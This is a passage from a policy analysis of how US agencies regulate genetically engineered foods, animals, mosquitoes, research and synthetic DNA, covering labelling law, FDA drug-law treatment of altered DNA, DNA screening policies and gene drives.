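Consumers who wanted labels turned to legislators, and had more success in the states than in Congress. Connecticut and Maine passed labelling laws that would take effect only if enough other states did the same. Vermont's 2014 law had no such condition and required labels on many engineered foods from July 1, 2016. Food manufacturers sued, but a federal judge refused to block the law. Some large companies decided to label their products nationwide, because separate packaging for a state of about 600,000 people made little sense.

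The industry wanted Congress to override these state laws. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Agricultural Biotechnology*, the House passed a bill in July 2015 that would have replaced them with a voluntary certification program and set up a new notification system for engineered plants used in food. The Senate did not pass it. A compromise became law on July 29, 2016, four weeks after Vermont's law took effect. It overrode the state laws and required national disclosure, but left FDA's safety powers unchanged.

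Preemption had also been central to the failed bills of 1977, when universities wanted protection from city councils. In 2016, a state law already in force gave the industry a stronger reason to accept a federal requirement. Congress therefore acted on labeling, the issue that threatened to disrupt the national market, and treated the label as consumer information, not a safety measure.

The new law put USDA in charge of disclosure and let companies choose between text, a symbol and an electronic link, such as a code that shoppers scan with a phone. It applied to "bioengineered" food, which it defined as food containing genetic material altered in ways that conventional breeding or nature could not achieve. It gave USDA no power to recall food over a missing disclosure. Disclosure became mandatory on January 1, 2022. SupplySide Food & Beverage Journal's *FDA issues guidelines on plant foods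 produced using genome editing* lists fourteen covered foods, including maize, soybeans, papaya and sugar beet.

USDA's regulations left out highly refined ingredients, such as many sugars and oils, if tests could not detect modified DNA in them. The grocery chain Natural Grocers, the Center for Food Safety and others sued. In September 2022 Judge Donato, who later canceled APHIS's crop rule, faulted USDA's treatment of electronic disclosure. USDA's own study had shown that shoppers had trouble using the links, and USDA had responded by letting companies offer a text message service. Donato left the regulations in force and upheld the exclusion for refined foods.

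The Ninth Circuit disagreed with him about refined foods in *Natural Grocers v. Rollins* on October 31, 2025. The statute's test is whether a food contains modified genetic material, and the court held that USDA was wrong to treat undetectable material as absent. Congress had passed this dedicated statute nine years earlier, but USDA still faced disputes over definitions, and the law's coverage of some of the most common ingredients in processed food was still unsettled.

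### Whether compulsion was unnecessary

The case for voluntary review appears strong. In January 2001 the U.S. Department of Health and Human Services stated that every engineered food on the American market had gone through consultation. GAO's *Genetically Modified Foods* counted 50 completed evaluations by April 2002, and FDA still describes participation as routine. If every developer takes part anyway, a legal duty adds paperwork and gives opponents something to challenge in court. AI companies that submit their models for voluntary testing can make the same argument.

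But developers had commercial reasons to take part. A food manufacturer or grain exporter would be reluctant to buy a crop that FDA had never seen, and a company that skipped the review would look careless in court if someone fell ill. The Pew Initiative on Food and Biotechnology quotes the Biotechnology Industry Organization as writing in 2000 that FDA's consultations and the other agencies' reviews were "critical to establishing and maintaining" trust. There were also few developers, and most were large companies that expected to deal with FDA again.

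Other laws also helped, because nearly every early engineered crop needed APHIS's permission for field trials, so a company could hardly launch one in secret. FDA's voluntary program worked alongside these compulsory ones, so its record does not show how well it would have worked alone. Gene-edited plants are a better test of the voluntary program because they can fall outside APHIS's rules. FDA completed its first consultation on one, a soybean with more oleic acid, in February 2019. In 2024 it offered developers a choice between a full consultation and a less formal meeting, but it has no sure way of counting those who choose neither.

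Ordinary food ingredients fall under the same GRAS exemption as engineered crops, and FDA made notice voluntary for them too. A federal court left that arrangement in place, and *Center for Food Safety v. Becerra* (Logan and Chan, 2022) describes the case as important for preserving the status quo. With these ingredients, though, many companies have not notified FDA. According to Covington's *FDA Issues Proposed Rule on Substances Generally Recognized as Safe (GRAS)* (2026), FDA points to tara flour, caffeinated alcoholic drinks and several other products that it learned about only after they were on sale or people had reported harm. The legal position was much the same as for engineered crops, so the difference in companies' behaviour probably came from the market and from the other agencies' rules.

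In August 2026 FDA proposed to make GRAS notices mandatory, with comments due by December 9. The proposal would exempt foods from engineered plants that went through the voluntary consultation, if FDA's published documents do not call for another notice. A developer that skipped the consultation and relied on its own GRAS conclusion would generally have to file a notice. This would achieve part of what FDA attempted in 2001.

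The obligation to file would still be weak. FDA concedes that it has no authority to require approval of GRAS substances, so companies could keep selling them while it reviewed their notices. It also does not claim that failing to file would make a food illegal, only that it would consider the failure when choosing which products to investigate. The statute may not allow even this. *Self-GRAS No More*, an analysis by the law firm Arnall Golden Gregory, predicts a significant legal challenge, and the Secretary of Health and Human Services has asked Congress for more authority.

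## Engineered animals and mosquitoes under animal drug and pesticide law

Congress has never put one agency in charge of genetically engineered animals. The 1986 framework listed them under APHIS and the laws on animal disease, but those laws had little to do with a goat that makes medicine in its milk or a salmon that grows unusually fast. When developers began approaching FDA in the mid-1990s, the agency took on regulating these animals by treating the added DNA as a drug. An engineered mosquito had a more difficult review, which passed through three agencies in turn.

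### How added DNA became an animal drug

The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act defines drugs to include any article, other than food, meant to affect "the structure or any function of the body" of people or animals. Scientists engineer an animal by assembling a stretch of DNA, called a construct, and inserting it into the animal's genome. FDA reasons that the construct is a drug because it is meant to change how the animal's body works. On this reading, the animal and every descendant that inherits the construct carry a drug but are not drugs themselves.

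FDA published this interpretation as guidance in January 2009. *Regulation of Genetically Engineered Animals Containing Heritable Recombinant DNA Constructs* (2015), FDA's reissue with no material change, explains the requirements. Developers needed premarket approval, as for a human medicine, and had to show that the construct was safe for the animal, that food from the animal was safe, and that the construct worked. A fast-growing fish, for example, had to grow as fast as its developer claimed. FDA also wanted an environmental assessment and evidence that the trait stayed stable over several generations. Because a construct can land in a different place in the genome each time, FDA generally treated each successful insertion as a separate drug.

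These are strong powers, but Congress designed them for products such as antibiotics and hormones. FDA conceded in the guidance that how some requirements applied to animals "may not be obvious". Where the regulations required a company to describe how it manufactured its drug, for example, the developer had to describe how it bred the animals.

### The argument over the statute's words

In 2016 a coalition of environmental groups, fishing associations and the Quinault Indian Nation challenged FDA's approval of an engineered salmon. Their broadest claim was that FDA had no authority over engineered animals. Judge Vince Chhabria of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California rejected that claim in December 2019 in *Institute for Fisheries Resources v. Hahn*.

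The plaintiffs argued that a salmon's genes are not drugs in the ordinary sense of the word, and that the definition, read literally, would cover even a bicycle. The neighbouring parts of the definition concern medicine and disease, which they said suggested that Congress had only medical products in mind. They also noted that most of FDA's conditions dealt with where the company could keep its fish, so the agency seemed to be regulating animals rather than a drug.

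Chhabria answered that courts must follow a definition that Congress has written, even an odd one, and that the Supreme Court had already held this one to be deliberately broad. He thought the rest of the Act made clear why exercise bikes fall outside the definition. A construct that makes salmon grow, by contrast, serves the same purpose as the animal growth hormones that FDA already regulates. On the conditions, he said that controlling the fish was the only practical way to control the DNA inside them. If a drug cured a fatal disease but left patients briefly contagious with mumps, he reasoned, FDA could make quarantine a condition of using it without claiming that the patients were drugs.

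Later laws also supported FDA's authority to review engineered animals. In 2004 Congress barred these animals from a quicker, conditional form of approval, a step that would make little sense if FDA could not review them at all. But it also meant that developers had to use the full approval procedure.

Chhabria called FDA's view the best interpretation of the statute and based his ruling on its plain language. FDA's mandate therefore depends less on *Chevron*, the overruled doctrine of deference to agencies, than some other stretched mandates do. But this is one district judge's ruling, and another court might give the bicycle example more weight.

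### Twenty years for a salmon

The fish in the case was AquAdvantage, an Atlantic salmon with added DNA from a Chinook salmon and an ocean pout. It reaches full size in about half the usual time. It came out of research at Memorial University of Newfoundland in the 1980s, and AquaBounty, which acquired the rights, was among the first to bring an engineered animal to FDA. FDA's *AquAdvantage Salmon* records that the agency released a draft environmental assessment in December 2012. The agency approved the fish on November 19, 2015, roughly twenty years after its first contacts with the company.

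FDA had approved engineered animals before, starting in 2009 with a goat whose milk contains an anticoagulant. That animal produced a medicine for people, so drug law suited it. The salmon was the first engineered animal that FDA approved as food. The most serious worry was that escaped fish might compete or breed with wild salmon, including an endangered population in the Gulf of Maine. FDA required AquaBounty to raise only sterile females for sale and to keep them in tanks on land rather than in ocean pens. The company produced eggs on Prince Edward Island in Canada and raised the fish first in Panama and later in Indiana.

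In November 2020 Chhabria decided the rest of the case, *Institute for Fisheries Resources et al v. Burwell et al* (2020), in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. FDA had set out to determine how likely the salmon were to escape and establish a wild population, and how much harm they would do if they did. It had carefully examined the likelihood and found it very low, but it had not really examined the harm. Chhabria admitted that this might look like a technicality, but every new farm would raise the chance of escape, and FDA had already relied on its first assessment to approve the Indiana site. He also held that the agency had not justified its finding that the salmon would have no effect on the endangered population.

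The case also showed that the statute was an awkward fit for engineered animals. FDA argued that in judging a drug's safety, it could consider only the treated animal, the people giving the drug and the people eating the animal. On that view, FDA would have to study the danger to wild salmon under environmental law and then ignore the result when judging the drug's safety. Chhabria disagreed, because the Act defines safety in terms of the health of "man or animal", and wild salmon are animals. FDA also claimed that its rules against escape protected the engineered fish from the wild ones, because interbreeding would spoil the purity of the drug. Chhabria found this strange but accepted that the rules protected both.

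He left the approval in force while FDA redid its analysis, because cancelling it would probably have meant destroying the stock. The agency took almost four years. In September 2024, after 1,728 comments, FDA's *Amended Environmental Assessment for Production of AquAdvantage Salmon* (2024) again concluded that the fish would have no significant effect on the American environment.

By then the business was nearly finished. On December 11, 2024, AquaBounty (2024) announced that it had run out of cash and would close its last working farm and cull the remaining fish. Mongabay's *Campaigners celebrate as firm making first ever GMO fish ceases operations* (2024) reports that sales of the salmon peaked at about $2.9 million in 2022, when the company was still losing a lot of money, and that most went to three buyers. By 2019, about 80 companies, including Walmart and Costco, had promised not to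 sell engineered salmon.

Dana Perls of Friends of the Earth told Mongabay that people did not want to eat the fish. Alison Van Eenennaam, an animal biotechnology specialist who had served on a committee reviewing FDA's work, blamed twenty years of activist lawsuits. The lawsuit over the approval was much shorter, and neither of Chhabria's rulings stopped production. But retailers had made their promises before the first commercial-scale harvest in 2021, so shoppers had little chance to show what they wanted. The small company had also earned nothing from the fish during the long review.

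### The aquarium fish that FDA let pass

FDA handled a different engineered fish in a few months. GloFish are zebrafish with added sea coral DNA that makes them glow red under certain light. In the fall of 2003, the head of Yorktown Technologies, the company behind them, asked FDA for its views. Officials looked at the company's website and consulted APHIS. On December 9, FDA announced that it saw no reason to regulate the fish, because people do not eat them and it had no evidence that they threatened the environment more than ordinary zebrafish, which Americans had long kept. California had banned the sale of GloFish five days earlier, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *GloFish zoom to market*.

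Opponents sued FDA for failing to require approval or study the environmental effects. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled against them in March 2005 and refused to reconsider a year later (*International Center for Technology Assessment v. Thompson*, 2006). FDA had declined to enforce the law, and courts generally cannot review that choice. The decision not to regulate also did not require an environmental study, as with FDA's policy on engineered crops. FDA therefore won quickly on a fish it had barely examined, although it faced years of litigation over the salmon, which it had studied at length.

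FDA was probably right that the glow made little difference to the risk. But Mongabay's *GM fish engineered to glow in the dark are found in Brazil creeks* (2022) describes escaped GloFish in the Atlantic Forest and a study that recommended nets at fish farms to prevent more escapes. Those creeks are warmer than most American rivers, and ordinary zebrafish would also be non-native there. A formal assessment could have examined where in the United States the fish might survive.

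FDA's broad definition made this kind of discretion unavoidable. If the agency enforced it everywhere, scientists would need approval for each line of engineered laboratory mice, so FDA excused them in its 2009 guidance.

### Pigs that resist a virus

FDA enlarged the category again to cover gene editing. In January 2017 it issued a draft that extended its guidance to all "intentionally altered" DNA. Many edits only remove or change some of an animal's own DNA. Because a deletion adds no construct, the agency treats the alteration itself as the regulated article. An alteration fits the word "article" less easily than an inserted construct does, and Chhabria's ruling did not settle whether it qualifies, because the ruling concerned a specific piece of inserted DNA.

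The final version, FDA's *Heritable Intentional Genomic Alterations in Animals* (2024), sorts alterations by risk:

| Category | What the developer must do before sale |
|---|---|
| 1: for example, laboratory mice kept in containment | Nothing |
| 2: alterations whose risks FDA understands and considers under control | Submit data on risk; FDA aims to answer within 180 days |
| 3: everything else | Apply for full approval |

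When FDA puts an animal in the middle category, it is only promising not to enforce the approval requirement, not finding that the animal is safe. It can also change its mind.

On April 30, 2025, the pig-breeding company PIC announced that FDA had approved pigs that resist porcine reproductive and respiratory syndrome, a viral disease that causes failed pregnancies and breathing trouble (PIC, 2025). FDA's *Freedom of Information Summary NADA 141-609* explains that the developers deleted one section of a single gene, CD163. Pigs that inherit the deletion from both parents resist the virus.

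The approval shows that drug law can get gene-edited livestock to market, and that how an edit is regulated can depend on its purpose. The 2024 guidance offers a lighter route for changes that breeders could in theory have achieved by conventional means, but not if the developer intends them to affect disease, even by protecting the animal from it. An edit that changed the colour of a pig's coat might qualify if it left the meat unchanged. The Breakthrough Institute's *New Livestock Biotechnology Guidance Misses the Mark* argues that FDA still pays too much attention to the type of genetic change and demands unnecessary data on low-risk animals.

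There is a reasonable answer for the pigs. Drugs are commonly used to prevent disease, and a farmer who pays extra for resistant animals benefits if someone has checked that they are resistant. That argument is much weaker for traits that buyers can judge for themselves, such as how fast a fish grows. The Pig Site's *FDA approves technology used to breed PRRS-resistant pigs* (2025) reported that, according to PIC, approval would not automatically start American sales of the pigs.

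### Who regulates farm animals

USDA inspects meat and protects livestock from disease, so it has its own claim to oversee engineered farm animals. In December 2020 it proposed to take over most of this oversight from FDA for cattle, pigs, sheep, goats and other species that it inspects at slaughter. The following month, just before the first Trump administration left office, USDA and FDA's parent department signed an agreement to transfer it. FDA's commissioner, Stephen Hahn, objected publicly, and the transfer never took effect.

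The dispute was mainly over whether an edited cow is a farm animal or a carrier of an animal drug. USDA's supporters wanted an agency that knew livestock and would review familiar changes quickly. FDA had decades of experience with animal drug safety and clear power to require approval.

In May 2024 the two agencies signed a memorandum of understanding to clarify their roles and announced it alongside the new guidance (Covington, *FDA Updates Its Approach to Genomic Alterations in Animals*, 2024). FDA kept the review of the alteration and agreed to share information with USDA, which handles slaughter inspection and meat labels. This settled the question in practice, but only for as long as both agencies want it to, because a memorandum does not change either agency's statute. NSCEB staff want Congress to require such agreements and keep them up to date.

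### The mosquito that changed agencies

The British company Oxitec engineered mosquitoes to reduce the population that spreads dengue. It releases males, which do not bite. They mate with wild females, and only the male offspring survive, so the number of biting females falls. NSCEB staff set out how American agencies and Brazil dealt with the project:

| Years | United States | Brazil |
|---|---|---|
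| 2010 | Application to USDA for field trials | |
| 2011 | USDA hands the project to FDA | Review begins |
| 2011–2016 | FDA conducts an environmental assessment | Review continues |
| 2018–2020 | Application to EPA for field trials | Approval for commercial sale in 2020 |
| 2021–2024 | Field trials under EPA | |

As of January 2026 the mosquito still had no approval for sale in the United States.

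APHIS, FDA and EPA each had a possible legal basis for regulating the mosquito. APHIS already regulated some engineered insects under its plant pest authority, but a mosquito that bites people hardly fits that category. FDA could treat the inserted DNA as an animal drug, but it would then have to decide whether a drug meant to kill an animal's female offspring was safe for that animal. EPA had the simplest basis, because the mosquito, like ice-minus bacteria, was meant to reduce a pest.

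FDA accepted this in October 2017, when it issued guidance that left products for controlling mosquito populations to EPA. Congress had not changed either statute in the meantime, so the agencies could have reached the same answer in 2010, before FDA spent about five years on an environmental assessment of a product it would then hand over to EPA.

The comparison with Brazil needs some care because Oxitec replaced its first strain of mosquito with a newer one during these years, so the American timeline covers more than one product and decision. Brazil also suffers far more from dengue, which gave its regulators a stronger reason to accept some uncertainty. NSCEB staff credit the releases there with cutting the number of dengue-spreading mosquitoes by 90%, but that does not show that fewer people fell ill. None of this excuses the changes of agency, which delayed the mosquito without leading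 to any decision that made it safer.

### Protection or delay

Chhabria gave the best reason for tolerating FDA's treatment of altered DNA as a drug. He twice asked the salmon's opponents who would regulate engineered animals if FDA could not, and they had no real answer. He warned of "a regulatory void" in which companies could engineer animals with no meaningful oversight. Stasi and Meinhold (2020), who examined how FDA's guidance applies to gene-edited animals, also concluded that the agency should keep treating altered DNA as a new animal drug.

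Without drug law, FDA could still have acted against salmon that were dangerous to eat, and states could have banned the fish, as California did with GloFish. But FDA used its power under drug law to keep the salmon out of ocean pens before anyone knew what an escape would do, and no other agency had a clear power to do that.

The critics have a stronger case when they question whether FDA was equipped to judge ecological risk. The hardest question about the salmon was how it might affect wild fish, yet FDA denied that it could refuse approval on those grounds. *Genetic Engineering And The Endangered Species Act*, a law firm's commentary on the ruling, points out that FDA has far less experience with endangered species law than other agencies. The four extra years of analysis changed neither the conclusion nor the approval, but they produced a fuller account of the risk, which would have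 mattered if the company had expanded.

A statute written for engineered animals could have made ecological harm a ground for refusing approval and specified from the start which agency was responsible for mosquitoes. Approval under such a statute might still have been slow. Brazil passed a dedicated biosafety law in 2005, and its regulators still took nine years to approve the mosquito.

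## Research, DNA synthesis and gene drives that no statute clearly covered

The statutes described so far regulate products, and most begin to apply when someone wants to sell a product, release an organism outdoors or test a drug on a person. But some hazards of genetic engineering arise earlier. A laboratory can create a dangerous microbe that nobody intends to sell, and a supplier can ship DNA that is not a drug, a food or a pesticide. Officials found this gap in 1977, and the Coordinated Framework left most of it open.

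### Fogleman's case for regulating research separately

Valerie Fogleman, who doubted that TSCA covered engineered microbes, argued more broadly in the same 1987 article that the framework applied laws written for "technological end products" to scientific research, and that the resulting rules "appear to satisfy no one". She was mainly concerned with experiments that release organisms outdoors. An agency reviewing a first release has to judge the risk before anyone has run the experiment that would measure it, whereas it can ask for test results on a finished product.

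She also thought research had a stronger claim to constitutional protection than products, because experiments are part of how scientists form ideas. In her view, a law that banned a line of research because of what it might discover would probably be unconstitutional, but safety rules about how, when and where scientists do an experiment would probably be constitutional. She wanted Congress to put a single agency in charge of biotechnology research and to control products separately.

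Her account of the problem has held up better than her proposed solution. She granted that no clear line separates science from technology, which is why the 1977 committee had wanted one law to cover both research and production. A research agency would have had to hand each project over to a product agency at some point, and developers would have argued about when. EPA also dealt with part of the problem under existing law, first through permits for pesticide tests and then through its 1997 rule on other microbes. Her objection still applies most strongly to work that stays inside a laboratory.

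### Laboratories that take no federal money

An institution that receives any NIH money for recombinant DNA research must apply the NIH guidelines to all such research, including projects that a company pays for, according to the National Academies' *Preparing for Future Products of Biotechnology* (2017). Some private funders now impose the same condition, but a company that takes no money from NIH or these funders is still exempt.

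NIH enforces its guidelines by withholding funds. It can end the grant for the offending project, stop funding other recombinant DNA research at the same institution, or require advance approval for each such project there. This gives a university reason to watch its scientists. In 1980 Martin Cline, a physician at the University of California, Los Angeles, tried gene therapy on two patients in Israel and Italy without his university's approval. He lost federal grants and resigned as head of a department.

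The threat of losing NIH funding works only on people who need the money, and the penalty comes after the experiment. Cutting off a whole university would also stop much harmless research, so NIH has reason to do it rarely. NIH cannot fine or close a private laboratory that breaks its guidelines.

An estimated 25% of American research on human pathogens has no federal funding, according to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*. One binding law that still applies to these laboratories is the Federal Select Agent Program, which requires government authorization to possess certain listed pathogens or toxins, regardless of funding. Its list covers the most dangerous known agents but cannot include microbes that have not yet been made.

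The White House addressed that weakness in July 2026, but only for research with federal support. Its policy replaced oversight based on a limited list with an approach based on an experiment's possible consequences (Cobb, 2026, *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*). Private laboratories are still overseen under the list. Some scientists complained that the policy's wording was vague. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long favoured stricter controls, said that officials could implement it in ways ranging "from too permissive to too restrictive" (SEJ, *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*).

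### Screening orders for DNA

Biologists often buy DNA from suppliers, who build the requested sequence chemically and ship it. In 2002 scientists showed that they could build a working virus from purchased DNA, without a natural sample. Product law did not require suppliers to check what they were selling or to whom. Some began checking anyway, comparing orders with the sequences of known pathogens and asking customers to identify themselves.

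Congress did legislate on one virus, smallpox. A 2004 law made synthesizing it without authorization a crime punishable by 25 years to life in prison. Although Congress wrote the law for a single hazard, it defined the virus so broadly that the law arguably covered the harmless relative used in the smallpox vaccine, and suppliers worried that they might commit a serious felony by filling an ordinary order. In 2006 a federal advisory board recommended repealing the law.

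The same board recommended mandatory screening standards and a rule that federally funded researchers buy only from suppliers that met them. Officials instead chose voluntary guidance, which was easy to revise and needed no new regulatory system. The guidance, which the Department of Health and Human Services issued in October 2010, asked suppliers to verify customers, check orders against regulated pathogens and toxins, and contact the authorities if they could not resolve a concern (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026, *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*).

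The department did not finish a revision until October 2023. The new version was still voluntary, but it added harmful sequences from organisms not on the government's lists. It also covered resellers, research institutions and the makers of benchtop synthesizers, machines that produce DNA in the buyer's own laboratory.

States had meanwhile considered their own rules. A 2021 bill in Maryland would have required suppliers to obtain certification, but an industry group objected to "a patchwork of state laws", and the bill's sponsors withdrew it. California passed a narrower law in 2022 on purchases by state universities.

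The first federal screening requirement came from President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, which raised the concern that AI might help people misuse synthetic DNA. The resulting 2024 framework required federally funded researchers to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that declared they were screening orders and customers. It was due to take effect on April 26, 2025. By then President Trump had revoked Biden's order, and on May 5 he signed an order giving officials 90 days to revise or replace the framework. The new order also gave them until November to plan how to extend screening to research without federal funding.

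They missed both deadlines. Epstein and colleagues considered the 2024 framework rescinded, but ASPR, the federal health preparedness office, said on its page *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* only that agencies would revise or replace it. Some researchers could not tell which rules applied to them.

### The 2026 policy and the bills in Congress

The White House issued the replacement on November 5, 2026, and will phase it in until October 2027. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, an analysis by NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, describes a much stronger system. Recipients of federal life sciences money must buy from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must use screening software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified, and NIST will test them. New benchtop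 machines must refuse jobs that a verified screener has not authorized, with limited exceptions for offline use.

A researcher who breaks the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution. False statements may also bring liability under the False Claims Act, which the government used after Jesse Gelsinger's death.

This is a considerable improvement on asking suppliers to vouch for themselves, and it shows how much an administration can do through its power over grants. But private laboratories, companies and individuals can still buy from a supplier that does no screening. A later president can change the policy, as happened in the last two years, and NIST depends on Congress for the money to carry out its duties. Another objection, from Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University, is that the policy covers new benchtop machines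 but not the many already in use (王, 2026, *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*). Manufacturers may offer to buy those back but do not have to.

Only Congress can easily close the main gap. In January, Republican Tom Cotton and Democrat Amy Klobuchar introduced the U.S. Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026). It would direct the Secretary of Commerce to issue binding rules for everyone who sells synthetic DNA or benchtop machines in the United States. A House bill on the same subject followed on August 31 and went to committee, according to Policy Soup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026). A rival House bill would support voluntary standards and strengthen biosecurity "without regulation", in the words of the House Science Committee's *The Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act*.

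Binding rules have unusual support from the people they would affect. In June 2026, leaders of American DNA synthesis companies joined Nobel laureates, national security experts and the heads of several AI companies in signing an open letter that asked for mandatory screening (FAI, *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping*, 2026). But any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends in January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

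### Gene drives

An animal normally passes each of its two copies of a gene to about half its offspring. A gene drive is a genetic element that is inherited more often than that, so it can spread a trait through a wild population even if the trait doesn't help the animals survive. Scientists hope to use drives against mosquitoes that carry malaria and against invasive rodents. As of 2025, nobody had released an engineered drive in the wild.

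Product laws fit drives badly because they assume that a developer sells something and can stop selling it. A drive might need only one release and no buyer, and it could keep spreading after the developer had gone out of business. The statutes also divide drives by species and purpose:

| What the drive would do | Most likely agency and hook | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce a mosquito population | EPA, "pesticide" | EPA's usual permits assume a test with a boundary and an end |
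| Stop mosquitoes from carrying a disease | FDA, "animal drug" | The "treated" animals are wild, and nobody controls them |
| Reduce an insect that eats crops | APHIS, "plant pest" | The law is concerned with harm to plants |
| Remove invasive mice from an island | EPA or FDA | FDA's 2017 transfer to EPA covered only mosquitoes |
| Weaken a weed | APHIS, "plant pest" or "noxious weed" | APHIS has kept weeds out of its rules for engineered organisms |

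The two mosquito drives are the clearest example of the problem. Both might use the same species and spread in much the same way, but one developer wants fewer mosquitoes and the other wants harmless ones. Under FDA's 2017 guidance, EPA would regulate the first. FDA would probably keep the second, and would have to decide whether a drug designed to permanently change an animal population was safe for that population. TSCA is of little use as a backstop, because EPA decided in 1986 not to apply it to engineered plants and animals.

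Some agency could probably claim almost any drive that a developer openly proposed to release, so the problem is more uncertain jurisdiction than a lack of law. Uncertainty can still cause long delays, as it did when Oxitec's mosquitoes passed through three agencies, and those mosquitoes were much easier to contain than a gene drive because their effects fade after releases stop. The greater legal gap is in the laboratory. An accidental escape could matter more with a drive than with most engineered animals because a few escaped animals might be enough to start it spreading. Local biosafety committees review the containment of these experiments at institutions covered by the NIH guidelines, but such review is generally voluntary elsewhere.

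### A yearly ban on editing embryos for pregnancy

No permanent federal statute specifically bans starting a pregnancy with a genetically edited embryo. Congress has blocked it since December 2015 through a provision in the annual law that funds the FDA.

The provision relies on the rule that a drug trial may begin thirty days after the developer notifies FDA, unless the agency objects. Congress forbids FDA to spend money acknowledging any submission for research that would create or modify a human embryo with a heritable genetic change, and deems such a submission never to have been received. The thirty days therefore never start, and a trial that went ahead would be illegal. FDA can still stop these trials, but it cannot allow one even if the evidence is good.

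Congress has to renew the provision with each year's funding. In 2019 a House subcommittee left it out of a draft bill, and the full committee put it back a few weeks later. If it lapsed, FDA could still review and refuse each trial. But FDA, whose main job is to judge safety and effectiveness, would then be deciding what most people would regard as a moral question. Its authority also depends on treating an edited embryo as a drug or biological product, an interpretation that no court seems to have tested directly.

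The provision covers both less and more than a carefully considered law might. It does not stop privately funded scientists from editing embryos in a laboratory, or prospective parents from going abroad. But it blocks mitochondrial replacement, which uses part of a donor's egg to prevent certain inherited diseases and which Britain has allowed under licence since 2015. A dedicated statute could have set separate conditions for embryo editing and mitochondrial replacement. Still, the provision passed quickly, and no edited baby is publicly known to have been born in the United States, whereas a scientist in China announced the birth of edited twins in 2018.

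### Whether future products would fit

In 2017, a National Academies committee reported on whether the products that biotechnology might bring in the next five to ten years would fit the categories that EPA, FDA and USDA can regulate. It found the regulatory framework fairly flexible, but concluded that the agencies' jurisdiction left possible gaps and overlaps, and that their powers might suit a new product poorly even when it fell within their jurisdiction.

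The National Academies gave engineered cosmetics as one example. FDA did not review safety evidence before a cosmetic went on sale. If the maker intended the product to affect how the body works, FDA could treat it as a drug, but the maker would then need to go through the same approval process as for a cancer medicine. The National Academies saw no option between the two, although some products might qualify as medical devices, for which FDA adjusts its requirements to the risk. Congress strengthened cosmetics law in 2022 but still did not require approval before sale.

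Other products may fit none of the main categories. In 2013 a small group raised almost half a million dollars on Kickstarter to make glow-in-the-dark plants, and promised to send seeds to its supporters. The group planned to avoid plant pest DNA in the final plants, so APHIS had no authority over them, and they were not meant to be eaten or used as a pesticide. The project failed because the plants barely glowed. The Consumer Product Safety Commission can act on many products that other agencies do not cover, but it does not approve them before sale.

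The committee also expected the number and variety of new products to grow so much that they might overwhelm the regulatory system, and it urged the agencies to build up their scientific expertise. It did not assume that a new statute would solve this in time, since agencies must write regulations under any new law and may have to defend them in court. That is a fair point over five to ten years, but it weakens each time Congress puts the subject off. Eight years later, in *A Call for Congressional Action*, Buchman and Kovak (2025) wrote that some products fell outside the old statutes and that repeated calls for substantial change had gone largely unanswered. They wanted Congress to create a coordinating office that would look ahead for such products.

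### How well voluntary compliance has worked

The case for leaving these gaps open is that very little has gone wrong. No publicly known outbreak has come from DNA ordered from a supplier, and no gene drive is known to have escaped and spread. Funding conditions also cover much of the field. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* estimates that federally funded institutions make up roughly three quarters of American customers for synthetic DNA. Some experts think screening requirements are largely for show, because universities already supervise the people who place the orders. Others point out that building a dangerous organism takes practical skill that a buyer cannot get from a supplier.

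Professional norms have had some effect too. In 2009 two of the largest suppliers proposed a cheaper form of screening without review by human experts. Critics called it less effective than the screening many companies already did, and the suppliers dropped it within months. In 2015 the J. Craig Venter Institute, a research organization, reported that voluntary compliance with the federal guidance was pervasive.

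Later evidence is less reassuring. In 2024 researchers reported that 36 of 38 suppliers had been willing to fill orders designed to test their screening. The industry's main association, the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, called the test misleading because the suppliers knew the orders came from prominent laboratories at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. It said its members had screened both the sequences and the customer correctly. The reply is reasonable up to a point, since a supplier should treat a well-known laboratory differently from a stranger. But it means the test did not show what a stranger could have bought, so the result is not evidence that the system works.

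Interviews with 18 companies, also published in 2024, found that their methods varied, which the interviewers attributed to a lack of standard oversight. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) reports that the major suppliers commonly screened orders by 2024, while smaller ones did so inconsistently. It also mentions an illegal private laboratory that federal agents discovered near Las Vegas. Funding conditions don't constrain a laboratory like that, and professional norms probably have little influence on it.

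The absence of recorded harm is also weaker evidence of safety here than it was for engineered food, which millions of people ate for years. The main fear with synthetic DNA is a single rare event with very serious consequences, and twenty years without recorded harm cannot rule that out. The record does suggest that ordinary research does not constantly cause accidents, which is a good argument against licensing every experiment. It is much less useful for judging the risk from someone who deliberately looks for the supplier with the weakest checks.

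Competition makes it harder to eliminate suppliers that don't screen orders through voluntary action. The price of synthetic DNA has fallen much faster than the cost of the experts who investigate suspicious orders, so screening takes up a growing share of a careful company's revenue. The preamble to the November 2026 policy acknowledges that responsible companies have had to compete with others that skip the safeguards. Once the policy takes full effect, companies that skip them can no longer sell to federally funded laboratories, but they can still undercut their rivals when selling to other customers.

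## Australia and the European Union, which passed dedicated laws

An American company that takes no federal money can engineer most microbes in a sealed laboratory without telling the government, but an Australian company can't, because Australia's Gene Technology Act 2000 covers experiments as well as products, regardless of who funds them. The Act gives officials much of what Fredrickson's committee wanted from Congress in 1977. The European Union has had dedicated laws since 1990. Australia and the EU both treat the use of genetic engineering as a reason for review, yet Australian scientists and companies have obtained hundreds of licences, while European farmers grow almost no engineered crops.

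### One regulator for experiments and releases

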